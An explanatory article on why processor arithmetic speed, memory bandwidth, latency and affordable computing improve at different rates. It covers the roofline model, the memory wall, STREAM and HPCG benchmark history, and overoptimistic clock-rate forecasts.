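# Hardware scaling asymmetry: why arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and cheap public computing grow at different rates

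## The separate resources of a computer and how to compare their growth

Hardware scaling asymmetry is the tendency of a computer's resources to improve at different rates. A processor does arithmetic, memory holds the numbers, wiring carries them between the two, and all of it uses electricity and costs money. Engineers have improved each of these for decades, but a program runs no faster than the scarcest resource allows. A forecast of what computers will be able to do therefore depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. Popular accounts tend to focus on one number. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) criticizes using a processor's clock rate as a proxy for its performance, which comes from "a complex balance among many cooperating subsystems".

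### Six quantities in one machine

Take an invented desktop computer, with round figures to keep the sums easy.

| Resource | Invented desktop |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic throughput | 100 billion FLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 16 billion bytes (16 GB) |
| Memory bandwidth | 20 billion bytes per second |
| Memory latency | 100 nanoseconds |
| Power | 50 watts |
| Price | $500 |

Arithmetic throughput is the peak number of calculations a processor can do per second. It is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. A peak figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy, which rarely happens. The figure also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Chips can usually do more calculations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones,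 and the shorter numbers take half as many bytes to move. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of essays on hardware forecasting, therefore treats a FLOP/s figure as of limited use if the number format isn't given. The desktop here works on 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each.

Memory capacity is how much data fits in memory, and it acts as a threshold. On a 16 GB machine, a program that needs 20 GB either has to keep fetching data from a disk, at a small fraction of memory's speed, or does not run at all.

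Bandwidth and latency both describe the speed of memory, and people often confuse them. Bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between processor and memory. Latency is the delay between requesting an item and receiving it. The Washington University in St. Louis course slides *CSE560 Performance* illustrate the difference with a car that carries 5 people at 60 miles an hour and a bus that carries 60 people at 20. Over ten miles, the car takes 10 minutes and the bus 30, so the car has the better latency. If both must drive back for the next load, the car delivers 15 people an hour and the bus 60, so the bus has the better bandwidth. On the desktop, if a program requests one four-byte number at a time and waits for each before requesting the next, it receives 40 million bytes per second, a five-hundredth of the available bandwidth. To use all the bandwidth, the program must keep 500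 such requests in progress at all times.

Latency is also harder to improve than bandwidth. Patterson (2004), in *Latency Lags Bandwith*, gives several reasons, of which distance is the hardest to overcome. Designers can raise bandwidth by adding wires and memory chips in parallel, but a signal still takes time to travel, so a computer 300 metres away can never answer in less than a microsecond. Lower latency usually brings higher bandwidth, but raising bandwidth does not usually lower latency, and buffers that raise bandwidth can increase the delay.

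Computers mainly use two kinds of memory, DRAM and SRAM. DRAM, the ordinary main memory, stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. Its cells are small and cheap, but the charge leaks away, so circuits must keep refreshing it. SRAM stores each bit in a small circuit, typically of six transistors, which is faster but takes up much more chip area per bit. Designers therefore build main memory from DRAM and put a modest amount of SRAM on the processor chip, mostly as caches. These hold copies of data the program has used recently or will probably need soon. AI chips often add HBM, which is stacked DRAM placed beside the processor, with much higher bandwidth than ordinary DRAM.

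Caches work because programs tend to reuse the same data, but they do not remove the underlying problem. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) recounts a short calculation by the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee that shows why. Suppose the cache supplies 80% of the data and DRAM the other 20%. If each DRAM access takes more than five processor cycles, these accesses average more than one cycle per operation (0.2 × 5 = 1), and DRAM limits the program's speed however fast the arithmetic is. Wulf and McKee called this point the memory wall.

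Power is the rate at which a machine draws electricity, and also the rate at which its cooling must carry heat away. The desktop gets 2 billion FLOP/s per watt. Power can limit a design even when money does not. The National Research Council committee noted that a phone has to stay within a few watts because people don't want to hold a hot one. The last resource is price, and the arithmetic throughput a buyer gets per dollar is called price-performance. For the desktop it is 200 million FLOP/s per dollar. Price-performance figures commonly leave out running costs. The desktop would use about $53 of electricity if left on all year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

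### Machine balance, arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Machine balance is peak arithmetic throughput divided by memory bandwidth. For the desktop it is 100 / 20 = 5 FLOP per byte, so the processor can do five calculations in the time one byte takes to arrive. Despite the name, a high balance means that arithmetic speed far exceeds memory bandwidth. In *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance*, McCalpin rejected the older practice of using peak memory bandwidth, because memory systems seldom reach their advertised peak. He used the bandwidth a machine sustains on long runs of data that are not in its cache, which gives most machines a higher and more accurate balance.

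Programs have a matching number. Arithmetic intensity is how many calculations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. Let a program do F calculations and move Q bytes, on a machine with peak throughput P and bandwidth B. The arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the data movement at least Q/B. If the two overlap perfectly, the program takes as long as the slower of them. If they do not overlap at all, it takes the sum, which is at most twice as long, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of a 2025 online textbook from Google DeepMind, points out. Dividing F by the time in the overlapping case gives

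attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I,

where I = F/Q is the arithmetic intensity.

This is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, introduced as a guide for programmers, and which profiling software for today's AI chips still uses, for example OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*. Plotted against intensity, attainable speed climbs along a slope and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner lies where intensity equals machine balance. To its left a program is memory-bound, and to its right compute-bound. (Williams and colleagues write "operational intensity", because they count only the traffic that gets past the caches to DRAM. The examples below count bytes the same way.)

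A dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, is memory-bound on the desktop. With a billion numbers in each list, it takes 2 billion calculations on 8 billion bytes, an intensity of 0.25. The attainable speed is 20 × 0.25 = 5 billion FLOP/s, or 5% of peak. The arithmetic alone would take 0.02 seconds, but moving the data takes 0.4, so a processor ten times as fast would still need 0.4 seconds. A bigger cache would not help either, because the program uses each number only once. Storing the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 would halve the bytes and therefore the time.

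Multiplying two square matrices, each 10,000 numbers on a side, falls on the other side of the corner, where arithmetic is the limit. The job takes about 2 trillion calculations. A sensible program cuts the matrices into blocks of 100 by 100, small enough for the cache. Each pair of blocks takes up 80,000 bytes and is used in 2 million calculations, so the intensity is 25 calculations per byte. At 20 billion bytes per second, memory could support 500 billion FLOP/s, five times what the processor can do. The calculations take 20 seconds, and the data transfers, which happen at the same time, take only 4. More bandwidth would therefore not shorten the job, but doubling the arithmetic throughput would halve its time.

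Williams and colleagues compared two AMD chips to show what happens when only one resource grows. The Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed of the Opteron X2, but it used the same socket and so had the same peak memory bandwidth. The corner of the roof moved from about 1 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. Programs with an intensity below 1 could gain nothing from the extra arithmetic speed.

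The model gives an upper limit on performance rather than a prediction. It accounts for latency only indirectly. A program that requests its data too late gets less than the full bandwidth, which Williams and colleagues draw as a second, lower slope. The model leaves out capacity because it assumes that the data fits in main memory.

### What unequal growth rates do

Suppose arithmetic throughput in the desktop's successors doubles every 2 years and bandwidth doubles every 4. These invented rates equal annual growth of 41% and 19%. After 20 years, throughput has grown 1,024-fold (ten doublings) and bandwidth 32-fold (five doublings), so the ratio of throughput to bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1,024 / 32 = 32.

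In general, a resource that doubles every *a* years grows by 2^(t/a) in t years. Dividing by the growth of a slower one, which doubles every *b* years, leaves 2^(t(1/a − 1/b)). The gap is thus an exponential too, with its own doubling time of

1/(1/a − 1/b) years.

If one resource doubles every 2 years and another every 4, the ratio between them doubles every 4 years. With doubling times of 2 and 2.5 years, the ratio doubles every 10 years, so even similar growth rates produce a fourfold gap in two decades. Wulf and McKee wrote that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially." Gholami and colleagues quote this line and find the same divergence in modern servers.

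The effect on the two example programs is less regular than the formula suggests. Speeds are in billions of FLOP/s.

| Year | Peak throughput | Bandwidth (billion bytes/s) | Machine balance | Dot product | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 102,400 | 640 | 160 | 160 | 16,000 |

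The dot product's speed follows bandwidth throughout. A forecast that it would increase 1,024-fold in 20 years would be too high by a factor of 32. Reaching that speed would take another 20 years, because bandwidth needs 40 years to double ten times. The matrix multiplication keeps pace exactly with peak throughput for a little over nine years, so checks during that period would confirm the same forecast. Then the machine balance passes 25, the program becomes memory-bound, and by year 20 the forecast is more than six times too high.

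Programmers can compensate in the second case, but they have no comparable remedy for the dot product. Blocks of 640 by 640 would raise the intensity to 160 and restore full speed in year 20, provided the chip has about 5 million bytes of cache to hold them.

### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and price-performance

Moore's law describes only the number of components on a chip, though people often cite it to justify a single growth curve for all of a computer's resources. Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, until defects become so common that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that this cost was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965, observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. In 1975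 Moore slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the law's history.

Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip at low cost. In *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, a university lecture, Gropp asks students whether performance, clock speed or the number of transistors doubles, because the first two are such common answers. Neither performance nor clock speed follows from the transistor count alone. A designer who uses every extra transistor for cache keeps up with Moore's law but leaves peak arithmetic throughput unchanged. Memory bandwidth, latency and the price of a finished computer are even less directly tied to the transistor count.

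A separate rule, Dennard scaling, links smaller transistors to faster ones. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lower the voltage by the same factor. Current and capacitance also fall by a factor of κ, so the circuit switches κ times faster and uses 1/κ² as much power. Since it also takes up 1/κ² as much area, the power per unit of chip area does not change. The National Research Council committee explained that with κ at its typical value of 1.4, each generation could have twice as many gates (elementary logic circuits), running 1.4 times as fast, for the same power and cost. Dennard scaling held until about the mid-2000s.

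The power a chip draws as its transistors shrink depends on the voltage. If dimensions shrink but voltage stays the same, a chip with twice the gates at 1.4 times the speed draws about twice the power. The Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues on these grounds that transistor counts could not have kept growing for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would have melted. The argument is sound for chips whose transistors all switch at full speed, but a designer can also add transistors and leave many of them idle or slow.

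Even while the rule held, it made transistors faster but not the wires between them. Dennard and colleagues calculated that a shrunken wire has κ times the resistance and 1/κ the capacitance, so a signal takes the same time to travel along it. They warned that this would make the higher switching speeds hard to exploit wherever signals had to cross long lines. The 1974 paper is therefore an early statement of the asymmetry between calculating and moving data.

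Price-performance can change independently of both laws. Longer production runs can make an unchanged chip cheaper. A shorter number format can raise nominal FLOP/s per dollar with no change in the transistors, and a shortage can raise prices even as engineering improves.

### The uniform-scaling assumption

The uniform-scaling assumption is the premise that all hardware resources improve at the same rate. Few people would defend it if asked, but it is usually assumed without being stated when someone extends a curve of FLOP/s or transistor counts to predict when some task will become possible. This method would work if the premise were true, because with *a* equal to *b* the gap never grows, machine balance stays constant, and any one resource can stand in for the rest. Patterson wrote that "If everything improves at the same rate, then nothing really changes". The method can also work when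 the premise is false, as in the first nine years of the matrix multiplication example, so a record of successful predictions is weak evidence for the premise.

Relying on price-performance alone is riskiest for low-cost public computing, meaning computers that ordinary people, schools and small groups can afford, such as budget phones, home PCs, consumer graphics cards and single-board computers. A large company short of bandwidth or capacity can spread a job over many machines, but a household has one machine and a fixed budget that has to cover every part of it. Suppose memory accounts for $100 of the desktop's $500 price, and the price of memory doubles. A maker who keeps the desktop at $500 can now fit only 8 GB instead of 16. Price-performance is still 200 million FLOP/s per dollar, but a program that needs 12 GB no longer fits in memory.

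## Supercomputers since 1990: fast arithmetic, slow data

Supercomputers are large machines that laboratories use to simulate weather, oceans or nuclear explosions. Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked the fastest of them by their arithmetic speed on a benchmark program called Linpack. The leader in November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), according to *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). On HPCG, a benchmark that moves far more data per calculation, it reached 1% of that speed. Computer scientists were warning of a gap between arithmetic and memory speed by 1990. The best-known projections greatly overestimated how fast it would grow, partly because they used the delay of a single memory access as a measure of memory speed in general.

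### The first warnings

In 1989 John Ousterhout of the University of California at Berkeley noticed that fast new workstations ran operating-system tests more slowly than their processor ratings suggested. His paper *Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast as Hardware?* (Ousterhout, 1990) reported results for ten computers. One test copied blocks of data too large for the cache. The MIPS M2000 was rated at 20 million instructions per second, 22 times the MicroVAX II's 0.9 million, but it copied 20 million bytes per second, only 6 times the MicroVAX's 3.3 million. A DECstation 5000 had 20 times the MicroVAX's rating but less than 4 times its copying speed.

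Ousterhout attributed a factor of three to four to the industry's switch to RISC processors, which use simpler instructions and run them faster. That switch could happen only once, but he still expected memory to keep falling behind because tight prices might encourage workstation designers to "skimp on memory system performance". In the 1989 version of the paper, which McKee (2003) quoted, he wrote that bandwidth "has been allowed to slip relative to processor speed".

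With their memory-wall argument, Wulf and McKee tried to put a date on the problem. Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, a note that appeared in a journal the following March, started from the average time a program waits for one item:

average access time = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Here p is the share of requests that the cache can supply, t_c is the cache's access time and t_m is DRAM's. Wulf and McKee chose assumptions that favoured the cache. They assumed that it kept up with the processor, so t_c stayed at one processor cycle, and that it never ran out of room, so the only misses were compulsory misses, which are requests for data the program had not touched before. They put these at 1% of requests and assumed that a miss initially took four times as long as a hit. With processors improving by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%, the time a miss takes, measured in processor cycles,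 grows by a factor of 1.80/1.07 each year, or 68%.

| Year | Cycles per miss | From hits (99%) | From misses (1%) | Average cycles per access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 2000 | 54 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.53 |
| 2005 | 726 | 0.99 | 7.26 | 8.25 |
| 2010 | 9,780 | 0.99 | 97.8 | 98.8 |

The averages match the published ones to within 0.01. A cache miss rate of 1% hardly matters when a miss takes 4 cycles, but it causes nearly all the waiting when a miss takes thousands.

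Wulf and McKee placed the wall at an average of five cycles per access, because in most programs at least 20% of instructions, or one in five, refer to memory. (Gholami and colleagues instead use 20% as the share of data that comes from DRAM.) On the assumptions above, the average passes five cycles after about nine years. Better caching that cut misses from 1% of requests to 0.2% would delay this by only about three years, because the number of cycles a miss takes grows fivefold in that time.

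Wulf and McKee added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", since earlier forecasts of an end to faster computers had all rested on unstated assumptions that later events overturned. Their own formula also has an unstated assumption: it counts the full delay for every miss, as if the processor always waited for one item before requesting the next. They noted that memory was already running at full bandwidth, so fetching data in advance would not help, but their calculation is based on access time and includes no figure for bandwidth.

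### Latency and bandwidth grow apart

Memory bandwidth grew much faster than access time improved. In *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, Patterson (2004) compared a memory module from 1980 with one from 2000. Bandwidth rose 120-fold, from 13 million to 1.6 billion bytes per second, while access time, or latency, fell by a factor of 4, from 225 to 52 nanoseconds. Capacity per chip rose about 4,000-fold. Patterson also found that bandwidth improved more than latency in three other technologies.

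| Technology | Bandwidth, improvement per year | Latency, improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 50% | 17% |
| DRAM | 27% | 7% |
| Local network | 39% | 12% |
| Disk | 28% | 11% |

For a processor, bandwidth here means instructions completed per second, and latency means the time one instruction takes. Patterson's rule of thumb was that latency improves by a factor of no more than 1.2 to 1.4 in the time it takes bandwidth to double.

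Wulf and McKee's 7% is the same as Patterson's rate for DRAM latency. If they had used his 27% for bandwidth and kept their 80% for processors, the gap would have grown by 42% a year instead of 68%.

Wulf and McKee's estimate for a single miss was more accurate. *Latency Lags Bandwith* put the delay to memory in 2004 at nearly the time needed to execute a thousand instructions. The Pentium 4 in Patterson's comparison could complete at most three instructions per cycle, and at that rate a thousand instructions take roughly 330 cycles. The 1994 assumptions give 726 cycles for 2005. The delay was therefore within a factor of about two of what Wulf and McKee had feared, yet many programs were still getting faster with each new processor. The average access time depends on how often programs miss and how many misses overlap, and neither stayed as they had assumed.

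### STREAM and the measured rates

John McCalpin had started to measure bandwidth directly in 1991, while working on ocean models at the University of Delaware. His benchmark, STREAM, was a very simple version of the long loops in such models. It runs four small loops, called kernels, over three lists of numbers, A, B and C. Each number takes 8 bytes, and s is a fixed multiplier.

| Kernel | Operation on each item | Calculations | Bytes counted |
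|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | C = A | 0 | 16 |
| Scale | B = s × C | 1 | 16 |
| Add | C = A + B | 1 | 24 |
| Triad | A = B + s × C | 2 | 24 |

The lists are much larger than the cache, so nearly every item comes from DRAM. The program runs each kernel about ten times and reports the fastest run, excluding the first. Triad does 2 calculations for every 24 bytes of data, an arithmetic intensity of 1/12, so it is memory-bound on practically any machine.

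Many processors read a block of memory before overwriting it, but by convention STREAM does not count this extra traffic. McCalpin explains in his notes to a conference talk, *SC16 Invited Talk* (2016), that the real traffic can then be a third higher than the reported figure for Add and Triad, and 50% higher for Copy and Scale.

Linpack, at the other extreme, solves a large system of linear equations in which almost every coefficient is non-zero. Most of the work resembles matrix multiplication, so the result is close to peak arithmetic throughput and depends little on bandwidth. A buyer who knows both scores can roughly predict how a program between the two will run. In the 1990s McCalpin tested an ocean model on a range of machines and found that its speed correlated well with sustained bandwidth but poorly with SPECfp92, a standard arithmetic benchmark of the time.

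The choice of benchmark also affected which computers looked cheap for their speed. Traditional vector supercomputers, which apply each instruction to a long list of numbers, could load or store about one number per calculation. Machines with several cached microprocessors sharing a memory typically sustained only 5–10% of the bandwidth their arithmetic units needed. The vector machines generally cost more, but McCalpin found that they always delivered more Triad speed per dollar than the cached machines. Buyers still moved to microprocessors during the 1990s. McCalpin described this shift in an interview, *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends* (Trader, 2016), as a technology with lower performance but dramatically lower prices displacing the dominant one.

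After 25 years of results, McCalpin, in *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems*, summarised the trends as follows.

| Resource | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per processor socket | up 50–60% |
| Memory bandwidth | up about 23% |
| Memory latency | about 4% longer |
| Network bandwidth | up about 20% |
| Network latency | about 20% shorter |

McCalpin found that memory latency was getting worse, whereas Patterson had found it improving by 7% a year. Their results differ because Patterson's figure is for the memory module alone, while McCalpin's includes the time a request spends inside the processor on its way to memory and back. *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* (McCalpin, 2021) repeated the same five rates.

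Dividing the first rate by the second (1.50/1.23 to 1.60/1.23) shows that machine balance worsened by 22–30% a year, with the ratio doubling every 2.6 to 3.5 years. McCalpin's own chart of selected servers shows a slower rise of 14.2% a year, doubling every 5.2 years. He chose machines that had sold well and had very good memory systems for their time, which probably explains at least part of the difference. His chart is a better guide to what a careful buyer could get, but the higher range better reflects the industry's general direction.

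Both rates are far below what McCalpin expected in the mid-1990s. In *Recent Historical Trends* (1996), he took the same 80% and 7% growth rates that Wulf and McKee had used and projected that balance would worsen by 73% a year. He got 73% by subtracting one rate from the other, but dividing the growth factors gives 68%. His projection closely fitted DEC, SGI and IBM PC machines from 1990 to 1995. Over a decade, growth of 73% a year multiplies the balance by 240, while 22% multiplies it by 7 and 14.2% by less than 4.

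Two errors of similar size account for the difference. Replacing the 7% for memory with the later 23% cuts the projected growth from 68% to 46% a year. Replacing the 80% for processors with 55%, the middle of McCalpin's later range, lowers it further to 26%. Processor speed grew more slowly partly because clock rates stopped rising in the mid-2000s. The memory error has a different cause, which also explains the good fit before 1995.

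### Requests in flight

In the early 1990s most processors with caches could handle only one miss at a time. Of the machines McCalpin tested, only the IBM Power2 could handle two. On the others, bandwidth could not exceed the size of one cache line (the block of data a miss brings in) divided by the latency. If latency improved by 7% a year, sustained bandwidth could not improve much faster unless the lines got longer. A projection based on access time was therefore reasonable for these machines.

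Designers then allowed several misses to overlap. Little's law, a result from the theory of queues, gives the number a processor needs:

data in flight = latency × bandwidth

McCalpin illustrates this with an AMD Opteron from about 2005, which had a latency of 60 nanoseconds and a bandwidth of 6.4 billion bytes per second. Multiplying the two gives 384 bytes, or six cache lines of 64 bytes. Each line takes 10 nanoseconds to transfer. The processor sends a request every 10 nanoseconds, so when the first line arrives after 60 nanoseconds, five more are on their way. The processor can then reuse the first buffer for a seventh request. Keeping six requests in progress keeps the memory connection in constant use, while making one request at a time would give the processor a sixth of the bandwidth.

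Overlapping memory requests spreads the wait for data over many items, though each item still takes as long to arrive. This helps only if the processor can predict what data the program will need. It can do this easily when a program reads through a list in order, but not when each item contains the address of the next.

The number of requests that must be in flight has also grown, because bandwidth increased and latency did not fall. By mid-2016 a server processor of Intel's Broadwell generation needed about 100 lines in flight. According to *SC16 Invited Talk*, each of its cores (separate processors on the chip) could track only 10 misses directly. Extra circuits that fetch data in advance helped, but reaching within 5% of full bandwidth still took six cores. These cores used 6 to 10 times as much energy as the DRAM they were reading from. Such a chip therefore needs some of its cores to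 request data, whether or not the program needs their arithmetic.

### Why bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic

Peak arithmetic throughput is the clock rate times the number of calculations each core can do per cycle times the number of cores, and designers can raise any of the three. In McCalpin's comparison, a typical Intel server processor of 2012 had 8 cores, each doing 8 calculations per cycle at 3.0 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 192 billion FLOP/s. Its 2016 successor ran at only 2.1 billion cycles per second but had 14 cores, each doing 16 calculations per cycle, for a peak of 470 billion FLOP/s. Much of the gain per core over the years came from wider vector units, which apply one instruction to more numbers at once. All of these improvements need only more transistors inside the chip and enough power to run them.

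Data from main memory has to enter a chip through its pins, the metal contacts that connect it to the circuit board. Bandwidth is the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each, and McCalpin found that both had grown slowly. More pins make the package and the board more expensive. Between Patterson's two processors, from 1982 and 2001, the number of transistors increased about 300-fold, from 134,000 to 42 million, while the number of pins increased only sixfold, from 68 to 423. Designers foresaw this in the 1990s. A table from a 1998 textbook by Dally and Poulton, reproduced in lecture slides from the OpenPOWER Foundation, lists annual growth of 71% in a chip's computing capability, 11% in its number of pins and 28% in its total off-chip bandwidth.

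The speed of each pin depends partly on how memory is sold. Ordinary DRAM comes in removable modules, and a server can have several on the same wires so that its owner can add capacity later, but sharing wires makes it harder to send signals quickly. In 2016, the fastest connections to such modules carried just under a tenth as much data per wire as the best point-to-point links could.

Another limit is DRAM's cell cycle time, the interval before the same group of cells can deliver data again, which had barely changed in 20 years. Manufacturers increased bandwidth by reading more bits at once and sending them in a rapid burst, until the smallest transfer from a standard module reached 64 bytes. This suits programs that read numbers in order, but a program that needs one 8-byte number from each block uses only an eighth of the data it receives, so much of the growth in bandwidth doesn't help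 it.

Latency grew because processors became more complicated. In 1990 a microprocessor typically had one level of cache, and since about 2008 most x86 chips from Intel and AMD have had three. To save power, the processor usually searches them one after another before it sends a request to memory. It must also check that no other core holds a newer copy of the data. In servers with two processors, this check usually takes longer than fetching the data.

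### Why many programs stayed fast

In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, the computer scientist Anton Ertl rejected the claim that every program must eventually hit the memory wall. He objected mainly to the assumption that the miss rate is fixed. A compulsory miss happens when a program first accesses data, so the number of these misses depends on how much memory the program uses and has little to do with how many instructions it executes. If a program uses a billion bytes on a machine with a bandwidth of 2 billion bytes per second, loading the data once takes half a second, whether the program runs for a second or an hour. Ertl also pointed out that longer cache lines reduce the number of misses, and that lines had grown from 16 bytes on Intel's 486 to 128 bytes on the Pentium 4.

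This is a better explanation than the one in HPCwire's *up against the memory wall* (2008), which credits larger and more sophisticated caches. Wulf and McKee had assumed a perfect cache, so within their argument no improvement to caches could help. But real caches were far from perfect, and making them larger did speed up many programs. Programmers also helped by dividing their work into blocks that fit in the cache.

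Ertl agreed that the gap between processor and memory was widening and that some programs would stop benefiting from faster processors. His objection is weakest for simulations that sweep repeatedly through more data than any cache can hold, because they miss the cache on every sweep, however long they run. The weather model WRF is one example. McCalpin told Trader that in 2006 it spent about 30% of its time on memory access and 70% on calculation, and that by about 2015 these shares had reversed. If the program did not change much, calculation sped up about 5.4 times as much as memory access over those nine years, a relative gain of about 21% a year. That is close to the 22–30% implied by McCalpin's general rates.

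He also mentioned fields that had not yet run into memory limits, and others where simulations had become more complex and so did more arithmetic per byte, often by accident. He found it relatively easy to pick two programs whose bandwidth needs differed by a factor of 100.

Patterson estimated that caches took up about 85% of the 211 million transistors in Intel's Itanium 2. In 2004 he also suggested that designers might have already fully exploited caching, copying and prediction, making the next remedy harder to find.

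Manufacturers could have increased bandwidth as fast as arithmetic speed, and some did for a while. In the early 1990s, IBM kept the machine balance of its RS/6000 line constant by using wider connections to memory, but at a considerably higher price. In the following decades manufacturers compromised. McCalpin wrote in his 2016 notes that they knew bandwidth limited many customers' programs and "have not let it degrade too quickly". In the decade before 2016, bandwidth per chip rose at about the same rate as the number of cores, so most of the growing imbalance came from the extra calculations each core could do. Graphics processors, which later became the basis of most AI chips, needed two generations of special memory to avoid a worse imbalance. The gap thus grew because of both physical limits and what customers would accept.

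### The exaflop machines

The best published comparison of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth on today's largest machines is between their results on two benchmarks, Linpack and HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient). Like Linpack, HPCG solves a system of linear equations, but nearly all of its coefficients are zero. Such sparse systems arise in simulations where each point in space interacts only with its neighbours. HPCG improves an approximate answer step by step, and each step reads all the non-zero coefficients. Each coefficient takes 8 bytes, plus typically 4 to record its position, and is used for one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic intensity is therefore about one calculation for every 6 bytes.

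HPCG rankings began in 2014 with 15 machines. By November 2025 they included 129 (HPCG, 2025), in a very different order from the TOP500's. *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) gives the November 2026 scores for the first two machines below, and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives the HPCG score for the third. Both columns are in petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP/s).

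| Machine | Linpack | HPCG | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

Fugaku, which dates from 2020, was designed with unusually high memory bandwidth for its processors' arithmetic speed. El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 9% faster on HPCG. A laboratory whose programs resemble HPCG would therefore gain little from replacing Fugaku with El Capitan, although the two are far apart in the TOP500. Between late 2020 and November 2026, the highest Linpack score rose fivefold, while the highest HPCG score rose by 38%.

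Forecasts of an exaflop machine generally referred to arithmetic speed. In 2008 a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, examined whether such a machine could exist by 2015 and identified power as the most serious obstacle. Extrapolating from the TOP500's Linpack results gave a date of 2019, because the previous thousandfold increase had taken eleven years, from ASCI Red passing a teraflop (10¹² FLOP/s) in 1997 to Roadrunner passing a petaflop in 2008. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first exaflop machine on the list in 2022, seven years after the date in the DARPA study and three years after the extrapolated date. The real delay may have been shorter, since insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) notes that China had several machines of this class that it did not submit. LineShine was the fifth exaflop machine on the list when it appeared in TOP500's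 *June 2026* (2026).

The extrapolation predicted Linpack speeds fairly well, but it was much further off for programs that depend on bandwidth. No machine has reached an exaflop on HPCG, and LineShine's record is 2.2% of that speed. At 6 bytes per calculation, an exaflop on HPCG would require memory to deliver about 6 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second. McCalpin told Trader in 2016 that even one byte per calculation, the traditional design goal, looked out of reach for exaflop machines because it would cost too much and use too much power.

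## The 10-gigahertz processor and the turn to specialised chips

A processor's clock rate is the number of cycles it completes per second, usually given in billions, or gigahertz (GHz). Around 2000, Intel and the wider chip industry expected ordinary processors to reach 10 GHz within the decade. Because of heat, clock rates instead levelled off below 4 GHz for years, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing almost as forecast. Designers could no longer use extra transistors to make a single processor much faster, so they used them for additional cores and for specialised processors, which are built for a narrow class of work.

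### The forecasts and the clock rates sold

In December 2000, *The future of Intel's manufacturing processes* (Shimpi, 2000) reported Intel's prediction that its 2005 processors would have at least 400 million transistors, run at 10 GHz and need less than 1 volt. Intel's newest chip at the time, the Pentium 4, had 42 million transistors, ran at 1.5 GHz and needed 1.7 volts.

Two months later Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel engineer, predicted in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) that a processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. Intel's previous long-range forecast gave him some reason to be bold. In 1989 the company had predicted 50 million transistors and a clock rate of over 0.25 GHz for 2000. The transistor count was about right, but the Pentium 4 ran at six times that clock rate.

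In March 2002 Gelsinger told a trade show that the typical desktop computer of 2010 would have a 30 GHz processor, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). Shortly before Intel launched its 3 GHz Pentium 4, IT World Canada reported that he had lowered his forecast to 15 GHz. He also expected handheld devices to go from 0.4 GHz to 5 GHz by 2010, but phones that year ran at about 1 GHz.

The industry's joint forecasts were more cautious. Chipmakers' associations from several regions published a roadmap every two years, with targets for the next 15 years. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) projected clock rates of 5.2 GHz in 2005, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The 1999 edition had projected only 4.15 GHz for 2005, but Design & Reuse reported in 2001 that processors were already reaching that year's target of 2.1 GHz. The 2001 edition therefore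 raised the targets, just before clock rates stopped growing.

Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2005 ran at 3.8 GHz. Its top six-core desktop chip of 2010 ran at 3.3 GHz and could reach 3.6 GHz for short periods. The last column below shows each forecast divided by 3.8 or 3.6.

| Forecast | Year forecast | Clock rate (GHz) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 roadmap | 2005 | 4.15 | 1.1 |
| Intel, 2000 | 2005 | 10 | 2.6 |
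| 2001 roadmap | 2005 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 | 5.6–8.3 |
| 2001 roadmap | 2010 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Gelsinger, before the 3 GHz Pentium 4 | 2010 | 15 | 4.2 |
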